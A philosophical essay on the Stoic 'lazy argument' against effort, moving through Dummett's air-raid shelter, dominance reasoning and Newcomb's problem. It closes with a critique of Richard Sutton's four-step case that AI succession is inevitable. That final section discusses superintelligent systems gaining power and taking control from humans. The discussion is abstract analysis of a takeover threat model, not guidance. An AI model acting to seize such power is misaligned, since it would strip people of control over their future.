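Ferreira tries to keep both Cicero's wording and Stoic determinism. He suggests that every event is fated together with its causes, and that "simple" and "complex" apply to descriptions of events, which can be more or less precise. "Socrates will die on that day" mentions no cause, so almost anything about what he did beforehand is consistent with it. "Milo will wrestle" already implies an opponent, so adding "whether or not he has one" makes it nonsense.

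Cicero's wording doesn't settle the matter, because he speaks of simple and complex *things* but illustrates them with sentences. The sick man is a bigger difficulty for Ferreira's reading. "You will recover" doesn't mention a doctor, just as "Socrates will die on that day" doesn't mention hemlock, so the reading seems to make recovery simple too, whereas Chrysippus said that it was co-fated with calling the doctor. Ferreira answers that the lazy argument's premises are true only of very general descriptions, and that a more precise account, on which recovery depends on the doctor, rules out "whether or not you call one". Ferreira still concedes too much to the lazy argument, because a description can be compatible with both calling and not calling a doctor even when the man would die if he didn't call.

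*Revisión de Crisipo de la teoría estoica del destino* (Gómez Espíndola, 2013) draws the distinction better, by treating an outcome as simple relative to one thing and complex relative to another. A tree will bear fruit whether or not anyone is watching, but only if it has matured. This also removes the worry that a simple outcome would have to be uncaused, since an outcome that is independent of one thing can still depend on others.

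The date of Socrates' death would still have to be independent of everything he might have done, and Gómez Espíndola thinks Chrysippus meant that. On this account, the earlier Stoics Zeno and Cleanthes had not made clear whether fate always overrides human effort, and Chrysippus limited the fatalism he inherited without giving it up entirely.

We can't be confident which of these scholars is right. But the reply to the lazy argument needs only the claim that *some* outcomes, including many recoveries, depend on what people do, so it would hold even if Chrysippus was wrong about Socrates.

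### Scipio's bedroom

Ferreira is still right that a great deal depends on how one describes an outcome, and Cicero shows this more clearly with a pair of sentences. Scipio Aemilianus, the Roman general who destroyed Carthage, died in bed one night in 129 BCE, and many Romans suspected murder. Cicero compares "Scipio will die" with "Scipio will die by violence in his bedroom at night".

Both predictions were true beforehand, and Cicero says that neither was truer than the other and neither outcome was more inevitable. He meant that a true statement about the future can't become false, any more than a true statement about the past can. That is correct, but it concerns only whether the predictions were true. They differ greatly in what Scipio could have done about them.

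Suppose that Scipio's enemies in Rome had sent a murderer that night, that a guard at the door would have deterred the man, and that they would have kept trying for as long as Scipio stayed in the city.

| Prediction | Sleeps unguarded | Posts a guard that night | Leaves Rome for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scipio will die | True | True | True |
| Scipio will die by violence within the year | True | True | False |
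| Scipio will die by violence in his bedroom that night | True | False | False |

The broad prediction in the top row holds whatever Scipio does, but the detailed one in the bottom row fails if he takes a simple precaution. In the middle row, a friend who says "they will get you this year whatever you do" is right if Scipio is only deciding whether to hire guards, but wrong if he is willing to leave.

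Cicero came close to this distinction elsewhere, when he mocked stories that the Stoic Posidonius had told as evidence of fate. In one, a rock fell from the roof of a cave onto the legs of a brigand called Icadius. Cicero remarks that the rock would have fallen even if Icadius hadn't been there. So the rock's fall was fixed whatever Icadius did, but whether it hit him depended on where he was.

### Description, date and alternatives

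The table suggests testing any claim that an outcome is inevitable by asking under what description it is supposed to be inevitable, by what date, and for which alternative actions.

An outcome is fixed, relative to a set of available actions, if it would happen under every one of them. If a detailed outcome is fixed, so is any broader outcome that includes it, but the reverse doesn't follow. Similarly, whatever happens by 2040 has also happened by 2100, so an outcome that is fixed for the later date may be avoidable for the earlier one. Adding actions to the set makes it harder to establish that an outcome is fixed, especially if they include what people could do together, as with the traffic jam.

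The same goes for probabilities. If a detailed outcome has at least a 95 per cent chance under every available action, then so does any broader outcome that includes it, but not the other way round.

We might have excellent evidence that AI systems of some kind will control the future by 2300, whatever any one country does. That evidence would give us no reason to conclude that this will happen by 2040, that systems resembling today's will be in charge, or that the major powers acting together couldn't prevent it. Even if many lines of research lead to powerful AI, this would support the broad claim much better than the specific ones.

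People who want to prevent succession can make the opposite mistake. Stopping one company's project shows that a specific predicted outcome was avoidable, but it might only delay succession, like posting a guard for one night.

Descriptions can also be too broad. Several of the prophecies that Cicero mocked came true only because almost anything would have fitted them. A sailor who was warned that he would die in the water survived a shipwreck, then died after falling into a brook. Philip of Macedon was told to watch out for chariots, and the sword that killed him had little chariots on its hilt. Depending on how one defines control, the prediction that "humans will lose control of the future" would come true if an asteroid killed everyone, or if people gradually handed most decisions to software that they could still switch off. Broader predictions are easier to call inevitable but less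 useful for deciding what to prepare for.

In the *Crito*, Socrates dreams that a woman tells him he will reach Phthia on the third day, and he takes her to mean that he will die. Phthia was in Thessaly, and Crito soon offers to send him to friends there. If Socrates had accepted, the prophecy might have come true without his death.

### The dog and the cart

A Stoic comparison appears to go much further than the Socrates example. Hippolytus, a Christian writer of the early third century CE, reports that Zeno and Chrysippus compared a human being to a dog tied to a cart. If the dog wants to follow, it is pulled and also follows, so its own act coincides with necessity, but if it doesn't want to, it has to go anyway.

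The best-known version of the thought comes from the Roman Stoic Seneca, who wrote that fate leads the willing and drags the unwilling. The line ends some verses in his *Moral Letters* that he translated from Cleanthes, who led the Stoic school before Chrysippus. Epictetus, a later Stoic, quotes the verses in Greek without this line, so Seneca may have added it.

Taken literally, the comparison leaves the dog very little. It can't choose the destination, the route or the speed. It can only trot along or suffer, so what it controls is its own attitude and how much the journey hurts. This may be good advice about something that nobody can change. Seneca wrote the letter to a friend whose slaves had run away, and he was trying to cure him of being upset about it. (The friend could presumably still have sent someone after them.)

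O'Keefe (2016) argues in *The Stoics on Fate and Freedom* that, on the literal reading, if someone with a snakebite were fated to recover but perversely refused to go to hospital, God would have a contingency plan that cured them anyway, with more trouble and pain. O'Keefe thinks we should resist this reading because it is inconsistent with what Chrysippus says about co-fated actions. He suggests Chrysippus could have meant that nobody can defy fate because any attempt at defiance is itself fated, and that vicious people who try only make themselves miserable, like the dragged dog.

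This seems right about the doctrine, but it makes the comparison rather poor. The dog's wishes have no effect on the cart, whereas in Chrysippus's theory people's wishes help cause what is fated. *Bivalencia, fatalismo e inacción en Crisipo* distinguishes non-causal fatalism, in which causes don't really explain what happens, from causal fatalism, and argues that Chrysippus accepted only the causal kind. The dog is a much better illustration of non-causal fatalism.

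Gómez Espíndola defends a limited version of the literal reading. External causes do sometimes force people to act against their wishes, and both the causes and the wishes belong to fate, like roots of one tree that obstruct each other as they grow. The comparison with a dog tied to a cart shows that fate can work in this way, but leaves open whether it always does. Chrysippus would then have advised people to accept events that don't depend on them and to try their hardest over those that do. If so, the comparison is useful only once we know which events are which. Someone who tells AI researchers or voters that they are the dog is assuming that the outcome doesn't depend on them, which is the claim that needs evidence. The comparison also depends on the dog being weak relative to the cart, and several large dogs pulling the other way might slow it down.

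The comparison is weak evidence for Chrysippus's view. Hippolytus wrote more than four centuries after Chrysippus died, and he aimed to discredit Christian heresies by tracing them back to Greek philosophers. He also credits the comparison to two men at once. Diogenianus was hostile too, but he names the book by Chrysippus that he is discussing and reports several examples from it in which people's wishes and efforts affect what happens. Where the two sources conflict, Diogenianus deserves more trust. Seneca's line is even weaker evidence, because it belongs either to Chrysippus's predecessor or to a Roman writing more than two and a half centuries later.

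Seneca may not have held such a bleak view. In *Paremvs Ovantes*, Zanker (2017) reports Richard Heinze's interpretation of a passage on prayer in Seneca's *Natural Questions*. On this interpretation, fate fixes "only the main outlines" of what happens and leaves some room for human decisions. Chrysippus would have disagreed, since he thought the details were fated too, through people's decisions. But both views allow a person to affect the details of an outcome fixed in outline.

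In Virgil's *Aeneid*, the goddess Juno sees this clearly. She hates the Trojan Aeneas, who is fated to settle in Italy and marry the princess Lavinia. In the seventh book she admits that she can't prevent this, but says she can delay it and destroy both peoples in the meantime. The marriage has to wait for a war that fills the rest of the poem.

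## The air-raid shelter: the argument in modern logic and decision theory

According to Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, a version of the lazy argument was very popular in London while the Germans were bombing the city in the Second World War. A siren sounds, and someone sets off for the air-raid shelter. A fatalist argues:

1. Either a bomb will kill you in this raid or it will not.
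2. If a bomb will kill you, it will do so whatever precautions you take, so your precautions will be useless.
3. If no bomb will kill you, you will survive whatever precautions you neglect, so your precautions will be unnecessary.
4. Therefore there is no point in taking precautions.

Some Londoners applied the same idea to particular bombs, saying that a bomb either "had your number on it" or didn't, and that trying to avoid it was pointless either way.

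The argument doesn't mention fate and, like one of the versions in Cicero, needs only the assumption that predictions are already true or false. Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language, came to it through a question about prayer. A parent hears on the radio that a ship sank two hours ago, and prays that their son was among the few survivors. Someone objects that if the son has drowned, the prayer can't help him, and if he hasn't, it is unnecessary. Dummett pointed out that this objection has the same form as the air-raid argument, which he assumed nobody would accept. So anyone who thinks it absurd to try to affect the past needs a better reason.

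### From "you will survive" to "you would survive anyway"

Suppose you will go to the shelter, a bomb will destroy your house while you are away, and you will survive only because you left. The fatalist starts from "you will survive", which is true, and infers "if you stay at home, you will survive".

Logicians have a reading of "if" that allows this step. On this reading, called the material conditional, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. You are not going to stay at home, so "if you stay at home, you will survive" is true. But "if you stay at home, you will die" is also true, as is every other conditional that begins "if you stay at home".

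Dummett's reply uses this feature. He counted precautions as effective if both "if you take precautions, you will survive" and "if you take no precautions, you will die" are true. On any reading of "if" that allows the fatalist's inference, both can be true together with "if you take no precautions, you will survive". So the last conditional is no evidence that precautions are ineffective.

This is enough to stop the fatalist, but it doesn't satisfactorily explain what makes a precaution effective. If every "if" is a material conditional, then a lucky charm was effective for anyone who wore it and survived. To rule out the charm, we need a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if things were different. "If you stayed at home, you would survive" is false in the example, because the bomb would hit the house with you in it. It doesn't follow from "you will survive" unless your survival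 is independent of where you spend the night. Dummett preferred not to rely on this stronger "if" because he thought philosophers found it notoriously difficult to explain.

Later writers have been more willing to use it. *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) uses it to separate the trivial and strong readings of "whether or not", which the sick man's argument also confuses. On the trivial reading, the fatalist's premises are material conditionals of the form *p* → ((*q* ∨ ¬*q*) → *p*). This form is true for any two statements, so it implies nothing about whether shelters work. On the strong reading, the premises are counterfactuals, and we have no reason to think they are true in general.

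A fatalist might try to repair the argument by changing the first premise to "either you are bound to die wherever you are, or you are bound to survive wherever you are". The conclusion would then follow, but the new premise leaves out the people whom a shelter would save, the only people for whom the decision matters.

### Why the argument persuades people

Buller (1995), in *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism*, observes that the standard argument was never as popular among critics as Richard Taylor's 1962 argument, though it has lasted far longer. If the standard argument merely confused two meanings of "if", we might expect people to have noticed sooner.

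Stalnaker (1975), in *Indicative Conditionals*, thought Dummett was roughly right about the mistake but hadn't explained why anyone makes it. His explanation is that each half of the argument is reasonable on its own. If you learned, before deciding whether to take shelter, that a bomb would kill you tonight, you could reasonably conclude that taking shelter was pointless. You could conclude the same if you learned that you would survive. But you have learned neither. Someone who has accepted one of the predictions can reasonably conclude that precautions are pointless, but that conclusion doesn't follow logically from the prediction itself, and the final "either way" step requires that it does.

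In *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, Bledin gives a similar argument about cats. Grandma Rose has two orange cats and a grey one, and Grandma Pearl has two grey cats and an orange one. One of the six has gone missing, and each is equally likely to be the missing cat. If it is Rose's, it is more likely to be orange. If it is Pearl's, it is more likely to be grey. So whichever grandmother lost a cat, the two colours are not equally likely. But three of the six cats are orange and three are grey, so the two colours are equally likely.

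Both what is likely and what you would be better off doing depend on what you know. Bledin therefore accepts that you are better off at home if you are going to die, and also if you are going to survive, but denies that you are better off at home when you don't know which. This seems the best explanation of why the argument persuades people, because on this view they reason correctly until the last step.

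### Dominance reasoning

Bledin's version replaces "pointless" with "better off", which makes it an argument about what to choose. Suppose surviving the raid is worth 100 units to you, death is worth 0, and a cold night in the shelter subtracts 1.

| | A bomb kills you | You survive |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the shelter | −1 | 99 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 100 |

Staying at home is better by one unit in each column. Choosing an option because it is better in every possible state of the world is called dominance reasoning. It seems to let you choose without estimating any probabilities, much as the lazy argument lets the sick man choose without finding out what is fated.

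Dominance reasoning is sometimes sound. In an example from the statistician L. J. Savage, which Jeffrey quotes in *The Sure Thing Principle*, a businessman is thinking of buying some property and considers the next presidential election relevant to its value. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. So he should buy without waiting for the result, since his purchase won't affect who wins.

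The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who developed one of the standard versions of decision theory, showed how the same reasoning goes wrong in a section of *The Logic of Decision* called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". In his example, someone argues for nuclear disarmament on the grounds that it is better to have disarmed whether war comes or peace lasts. But nuclear weapons may deter war, so disarming may make war more likely. Jeffrey says, in a passage quoted in *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011), that dominance reasoning requires the further premise that "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed". An advocate of disarmament could try to supply this premise, for example by arguing that the weapons prevent some deliberate wars but cause just as many accidental ones. The advocate would then need evidence for that claim about the causes of war.

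The air-raid table needs the same premise. The fatalist must assume that your chance of surviving is the same in the shelter as at home. People build shelters because they think the chance is higher in the shelter.

The table doesn't help with the comparison that matters most. The *'Idle Argument' Essay* illustrates this with a battle example it credits to the philosopher Jamie Dreier. If we are going to win, a small force makes the victory more glorious, and if we are going to lose, a small force means fewer of our soldiers die. It seems to follow that a general should always attack with a small force. But this reasoning never compares winning with a large force to losing with a small one, and the general may be choosing between those two outcomes. In the air-raid table, that corresponds to comparing the 99 in the top right with the 0 in the bottom left.

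Dominance reasoning also doesn't favor idleness in particular. If the shelter had cocoa and good company and your house was freezing, the same argument would support going to the shelter. It always favors the more pleasant or less burdensome option, because it assumes that your choice affects nothing else.

### The shelter in numbers

Suppose your chance of surviving is 0.95 in the shelter and 0.90 at home. The expected value of each option is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities *given that you choose it*:

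- Shelter: 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × (−1) = 94
- Home: 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 0 = 90

So going to the shelter is better by 4 units, even though staying at home looked better in both columns.

We can also work out how much difference the shelter has to make. Let *p* be your chance of surviving at home and *p* + *d* your chance in the shelter, so that *d* is the shelter's influence. Going to the shelter is then worth 100(*p* + *d*) − 1, and staying at home is worth 100*p*. The difference is 100*d* − 1, so you should go if the shelter raises your chance of surviving by more than one percentage point. More generally, an effort is worthwhile if its influence is greater than its cost divided by the value of the outcome.

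Since *p* cancels out, your chance of surviving anyway doesn't affect the decision. If *d* is zero, staying at home is better by one unit for every value of *p*, and the fatalist is right.

Bledin's own example instead divides the possibilities into a large bomb, which kills you wherever you are, a small one, which kills you only if you stay where you are, and no bomb near you. Each has a one-third chance, life is worth 100, death is worth −100, and taking shelter costs 1. Taking shelter then has an expected value of about 32, against about −33 for staying put. Dominance reasoning would be safe here, because taking shelter doesn't affect the size of the bomb. But neither option dominates, since taking shelter is better if the bomb is small and staying put is better otherwise. The fatalist's argument seems to work only because its columns describe whether you die, which partly depends on what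 you do.

The figures of 0.95 and 0.90 fit this division too. Suppose that of every 100 people, 90 have no bomb near them, 5 are near a small one, and 5 are near a large one. If all of them take shelter, 95 survive, and if all stay at home, 90 survive. The shelter makes no difference to 95 of them, so the fatalist is right about most people, but nobody knows in advance who the other five are.

A survivor may not know afterwards either. If you go to the shelter and survive, the chance that it saved your life is 5 in 95, or 1 in 19. Charlow points out in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision* that someone who survived a raid would usually think there was some chance that the precautions had saved them. This makes it hard to agree that precautions are pointless if you survive. Charlow says reasonable precautions always have a point because they reduce risk.

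Charlow thinks a smoker's version is more persuasive. A smoker who enjoys cigarettes might agree that they may as well smoke if they are going to get cancer, and that they may as well smoke if they aren't. The conclusion that they should smoke is still wrong, because smoking makes cancer more likely.

### High probability and low influence

The same calculation applies to an outcome that people want to avoid. Suppose a disaster is 95 per cent likely if nobody does anything and 90 per cent likely if people make an effort. It will probably happen either way, but effort doubles the chance of avoiding it, from 5 per cent to 10 per cent. The influence is five percentage points, the same as the shelter's, so if avoiding the disaster has a value of 100 and the effort has a value of −1, making the effort is again better by 4 units.

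Saying that an effort "doubles" the chance of success can also overstate the effort's influence. An effort that raises the chance from one in a million to two in a million doubles it, but its influence is only one in a million. It is worthwhile only if success is worth more than a million times as much as what one gives up to make the effort.

We can learn very little about people's influence from a single confident forecast, because the forecast averages over what they might do. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that people will make a serious effort to prevent the disaster. If an effort would certainly succeed, and the disaster would certainly happen without one, the overall chance of disaster is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1, or 95 per cent, all of which comes from the chance that people won't try. If an effort would change nothing and the disaster has a 95 per cent chance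 either way, the overall chance is also 95 per cent. So the forecast would be the same whether people had complete influence or none.

A high probability of disaster does limit people's influence if it is high under *every* available action. If disaster is at least 95 per cent likely whatever people do, no effort can reduce its chance by more than five percentage points, and if it is at least 99.9 per cent likely, the limit is a tenth of a percentage point. A fatalist can therefore legitimately argue from high probabilities, but only after estimating the probability of disaster separately for each thing people might do, including the most ambitious.

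### Causes, requirements and correlations

Chrysippus's word "co-fated" covers several kinds of connection. A doctor's treatment *causes* a recovery. A wrestling match *requires* an opponent, though having an opponent doesn't cause anyone to wrestle. An action may also be merely *correlated* with an outcome, in which case the two tend to occur together although neither helps bring about the other.

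An action can be required for an outcome and still have very little influence over it. Nobody can win a lottery without a ticket, but buying one usually raises the chance by only a tiny amount. Winning is therefore co-fated with buying a ticket, but this is a poor reason to buy one.

Correlation causes more trouble, because it can look just like influence. Suppose that the figures of 95 and 90 per cent come from records of people who did and didn't use shelters during earlier raids. Suppose also that 97 per cent of people in the suburbs survived and 87 per cent of people near the docks, where most of the bombs fell, and that these figures were the same for people who used shelters and people who didn't. If 80 per cent of shelter users lived in the suburbs, but only 30 per cent of the people who stayed at home did, the records would show exactly the original figures:

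- Shelter users: 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.87 = 0.95
- People who stayed at home: 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.7 × 0.87 = 0.90

In this case the shelters saved nobody. Where people lived was a common cause of both shelter use and survival. Moving from the docks to the suburbs would have made someone safer, but going to a shelter, as suburban people did, would have lost them a night's sleep without protecting them.

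In the 1950s Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, urged people to take seriously a theory with this structure, that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In Jeffrey's chapter *Decision*, a smoker who believes this theory thinks he has a 30 per cent chance of having the bad form of the gene. Smokers with the bad form have a 90 per cent chance of continuing to smoke and a 20 per cent chance of cancer. With the good form, the chances are 50 per cent and 1 per cent. The probability of cancer is then 0.093 for those who continue and 0.025 for those who quit, so quitting appears to reduce the risk by almost three quarters. But among people with the same form of the gene, the risk is the same whether or not they quit, so on Fisher's theory quitting is evidence of having the good form but does not lower the risk of cancer.

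Later research established that smoking itself causes lung cancer, so the theory was wrong about cigarettes. If it had been right, a smoker could correctly have reasoned, "Either I have the bad gene or I don't, and either way, quitting won't change my risk." The independence condition would have held, because quitting doesn't change one's genes.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers disagree about how much correlation should matter in cases like Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices offers you two boxes, and you may take both or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The being has already made its prediction and filled the boxes.

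By dominance reasoning, you should take both boxes, since the second is already full or empty and you get an extra $1,000 either way. But people who take only the second box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. If we use the probability of each outcome given each choice, as we did for the shelter, taking one box is better when the second box is more than 0.001 more likely to be full given that choice than given taking both. This threshold is again the cost divided by the value of the outcome, $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. As Jeffrey notes, even a slightly reliable predictor would meet it.

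The disagreement is over whether "more likely" should mean that the choice causes the outcome or only that it is evidence for it. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) argues that people should choose actions that cause good outcomes even if those actions indicate bad outcomes that they don't cause. Jeffrey's original theory used conditional probabilities without taking causes into account, so it seemed to favour taking one box. He later accepted taking both, and in *Decision* he argues that Newcomb's problem is not a genuine decision. He suggests that someone in that position is finding out what kind of person they already are.

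Tad Brennan, a critic of Chrysippus's reply, compares the lazy argument to Newcomb's problem. According to Bailly's course notes, *Brennan Chapter 16*, fate takes the place of the predictor, and being lazy corresponds to taking the extra $1,000. Brennan argues that whether the sick man will recover is already fated, and that in either case he is better off saving himself the trouble of calling a doctor.

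The comparison with Newcomb's problem breaks down over causes. If the being predicted that you would take one box and you take both, the money stays where it is, because the prediction didn't depend on what you actually do now. But if a man with treatable meningitis unexpectedly stays in bed instead of seeing a doctor, he dies. On the Stoic view, fate would have brought about his recovery through the doctor, whereas nothing you do now can affect what is in the box. So people who would take both boxes have no reason to accept the lazy argument. People who would take only one have a further reason to reject it, since they think correlation alone is enough to justify making an effort.

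So a defender of human influence can't rely on the word "co-fated". If the countries that tried hardest to control a technology also had the fewest accidents with it, the effort may have prevented accidents, or wealth and good government may explain both. Only the first explanation would show that another country could reduce its accidents by trying harder.

### What a fatalist has to show

Dummett's paper ends with a useful constraint on fatalism, which he reached by imagining a chief who dances to make the young men of his tribe brave on a lion hunt. The chief continues dancing for two days after the hunt is over, while they are still travelling home. Dummett argued that no one can consistently hold all of three beliefs about an action and an outcome:

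- the action makes the outcome more likely;
- the person is free to do it or not;
- the person can know whether the outcome occurs independently of whether they intend to act.

We usually assume we can find out about the past in this independent way, which is why the chief's last two days of dancing seem absurd. But we often can't find out about the future this way, because it depends on what we decide to do.

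Someone who says that AI will succeed humanity whatever people do is claiming this independent kind of knowledge. Astronomers have it about eclipses, because their calculations contain no assumptions about what anyone will decide. But a forecast of AI succession may assume that companies will keep investing and that governments won't stop them. Such a forecast is partly about people's decisions, so even if it is excellent, it can't show that those decisions make no difference.

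The fatalist therefore has to compare the chance of succession if people make a given effort with the chance if they don't, and show that the difference is close to zero. How close it must be depends on what people give up to make the effort and how much success is worth. Changing the chance by half a percentage point would not justify a night in the shelter, but it would justify an effort whose success was worth a thousand times what people gave up for it. The fatalist must also make this comparison for efforts that many people make together.

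This standard is demanding, but fatalists sometimes meet it, as doctors do when they say they can't cure rabies once symptoms have begun. Nobody can point to a similar record of failed attempts to prevent AI succession, so the case for fatalism has to rest on other reasons for expecting such attempts to fail.

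## Richard Sutton's four steps to AI succession

Richard Sutton has given reasons of this kind. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for founding modern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it rewards. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, published the transcript, in which Sutton argues in four steps:

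1. No government or organisation dominates the world with a unified point of view, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around inevitably gain resources and power.

All four steps seemed "clear and sure to happen" to Sutton. Patel agreed with the steps and the conclusion, so the two spent the rest of the conversation discussing how to feel about it and what to do. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that Sutton made the same four points in Shanghai that month. He made them again in Beijing in June 2026.

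### Whether the conclusion follows

As a prediction, the argument nearly works. If researchers understand intelligence and don't stop at the human level, things far more intelligent than today's humans will exist. These must be either AI systems or people whom technology has made more intelligent, and according to step four they will gain power. The purpose of step one is less obvious, but it is there to rule out anyone who might interrupt the other three. Sutton said in Beijing that power flows naturally towards greater intelligence, and that this is hard to stop because the world has no consensus, according to the edited Chinese transcript published by the news portal Sina (新浪网), *关于AI未来，图灵奖得主萨顿与人文学者项飙的一场激辩* (2026).

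But AI systems could keep gaining power without ever taking control. Suppose they hold 10 per cent of the world's power, however we measure it, then 20 per cent, then 25, then 27.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Their share always grows but never reaches 30 per cent. Sutton needs the stronger claim that the most intelligent things end up with most of the power.

Sutton's argument also requires the intelligent things to gain this power for themselves. A program that was excellent at designing drugs might make its owners very rich without having any wishes of its own. Sutton could answer that its owners would then be augmented humans. But if using a clever program is enough to make someone augmented, his conclusion is easier to call inevitable because it also covers a world in which elected governments keep obedient AI systems under control.

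Even if "augmented" means something more drastic, Sutton's conclusion allows two alternatives, and only the first is clearly AI succession. Someone could therefore accept all four steps and still expect augmented humans to stay in charge of AI for good. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton already thought in 2023 that people would inevitably augment themselves with technology.

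The argument also moves from "will" to "inevitable". If the four steps hold, succession will happen, just as Red Rum was going to win the Grand National. To show that it will happen *whatever people do*, Sutton would have to show that each step holds whatever people do.

Small doubts about the steps also add up. Someone who is 90 per cent confident of each step, given the ones before it, should be only about 66 per cent confident of all four (0.9⁴). If the conclusion follows from the steps, they should be at least that confident of it, because control could also pass to AI by another route, such as people handing over most decisions to systems that were not superintelligent.

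### The steps that depend on people

When Sutton says that researchers will work out intelligence, he is predicting the behaviour of a group that includes him. In May 2026 he gave a lecture at MIT about OaK, his design for an agent that sets itself problems and learns from its own experience. OaK would need reliable continual learning, the ability of a neural network to keep learning new things without losing the old ones. *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (The Tech, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we don't have it yet", though the field has needed it for 40 years. Two months later he left the AI company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that current methods need "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking".

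We can apply the lazy argument to Sutton's work. If people are fated to understand intelligence, they will understand it whether or not he founds a laboratory, and if they aren't, his laboratory won't help. He evidently doesn't believe this. Chrysippus would say that understanding intelligence is co-fated with doing the research. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed made a related remark. He thinks AI could use far less energy, but he sees no other research groups that believe this, and people won't work on the technical problems of something they don't believe in.

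Sutton could say that somebody else would do the work if he didn't, just as the sick man's brother would have called the doctor. This is plausible over a long enough period, especially since knowledge spreads. Jin Yezi's press interview *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026) reports him as saying that nobody can keep a technical secret for ever. But people affect how fast knowledge spreads, and Sutton is trying to speed it up. He co-founded the Openmind Research Institute, which makes all its research freely available so that no country can control it, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). The more he succeeds, the harder it will be for anyone to prevent the steps that follow.

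Step three combines a claim about what is possible with a claim about what people will do. The technical claim is that AI can improve beyond the human level. Patel's example was the board game Go, where AlphaGo could beat any human player and its successor AlphaZero could beat AlphaGo every time. Nobody's decisions will make such improvement impossible, but whether anyone builds systems far beyond the human level depends on companies, investors and governments. Sutton expects AI systems to design other AI systems eventually, and progress would then depend on fewer human decisions. So this step may be much easier to stop before AI systems begin designing their successors than after.

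Step one is true today, but the argument works only if it stays true. A general lack of consensus is also not enough, because people who disagree about how to run the world can still agree to ban something. Governments with very different ideologies signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be much harder to restrict, since the potential profits are larger and there is no harmless substitute. A ban would also have to work everywhere for as long as it was needed, and a single group could defeat it.

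Xiang Biao, the anthropologist who debated Sutton in Beijing, nevertheless expects governments to step in. He thinks that social tensions will become politically unacceptable before AI can replace humans, and that the danger of conflict will make the major powers step back, much as they did with nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Because those powers kept their weapons, the comparison is better evidence that governments will limit AI than that they will prevent succession. Still, Xiang's prediction could come true without the powers sharing a view of how the world should work, as long as they feared the same thing.

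Sutton seems to think that step one could fail. In his 2025 lecture in Singapore he urged people to resist calls for centralised control of AI, because he feared that central authorities would abuse their power and make cooperation harder. There would be no need to resist such control if it couldn't happen, and he is asking people to help keep the world decentralised, which is the condition his argument starts from. He might still believe that succession would happen under centralised control.

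### Does intelligence always bring power?

Sutton gave Patel no evidence for step four. The obvious evidence is that humans have far more power than other animals. Among humans, however, the link between intelligence and power is weak. For example, the physicists who designed the first atomic bombs did not get to decide where to drop them. A defender of step four could answer that differences in intelligence among humans are very small compared with the gap between any human and a superintelligence. That seems right, but it leaves the comparison with other animals as almost the only evidence.

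This comparison fits awkwardly with Sutton's other views. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he called language "a small veneer on the surface". In the Sequoia interview he said that humans differ from other animals only in degree and that society and culture give humans big advantages. If so, humans may dominate squirrels mainly because they cooperate and pass on what they learn, and only partly because each human is cleverer. Superintelligent systems might also be excellent at cooperating, but that is a separate claim about how they would behave towards one another.

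Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google raised a different doubt in a 2023 discussion of AI with Sutton. He said that history has almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and added that he wanted approaches that avoid dominance. The historical claim looks too strong, since humans wiped out the dodo. It also doesn't affect step four, because one species can lose control to another without dying out. Chimpanzees, for example, have survived, but humans decide whether to cut down their forests.

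Even if step four is a law of nature, it would bring about succession only if someone built things far more intelligent than humans. Gravity holds whatever people do, but a glass in someone's hand falls only if they let go of it. The law that intelligence attracts power might also work more slowly if people limited what AI systems could own or which machines they could operate.

Step four is still the fatalist's strongest case, because a time could come when it is true whatever people do. If superintelligent systems already ran the power stations, banks and armies, people might have no way to take back control. That would justify fatalism about the choices people had then, and it would make their earlier choices more important.

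### Forecasting what people will choose

Sutton's best answer is that he never claimed people's choices don't matter. In Beijing he admitted that his picture of the universe makes it look as if AI will develop regardless of what we do, but said this was the wrong way to think about it. In his view, our many separate decisions make the outcome almost inevitable. Individuals have almost no choice about the direction of the universe, which humanity chooses only collectively. But each person fully controls their own life, and can write novels instead of building AI.

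This is close to what Chrysippus said, and it doesn't stop Sutton from making a confident forecast. At half-time in a big football match, millions of British viewers get up to make tea, and grid engineers prepare for the surge in electricity demand. Each viewer is free to stay on the sofa, and one viewer doing so wouldn't spoil the forecast. The engineers can predict the surge because so many people have the same ordinary reason to make tea. In the same way, Sutton can point out that many groups want to build powerful AI, for profit, out of curiosity or because they fear their rivals, and that if one stops, the others will probably carry on.

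A forecast like this isn't fatalism, however reliable it is. The engineers would revise theirs if the match were on another day, or if the grid offered people money to boil their kettles later. Even a long record of correct forecasts made under the usual incentives wouldn't show what viewers would do if those incentives changed. Sutton's forecast assumes that the rewards for building AI stay roughly as they are, and he may be right that they will. But a government can't use that forecast to decide whether to change the rewards, because the forecast already assumes it won't. What is true of one researcher also may not be true of all researchers together.

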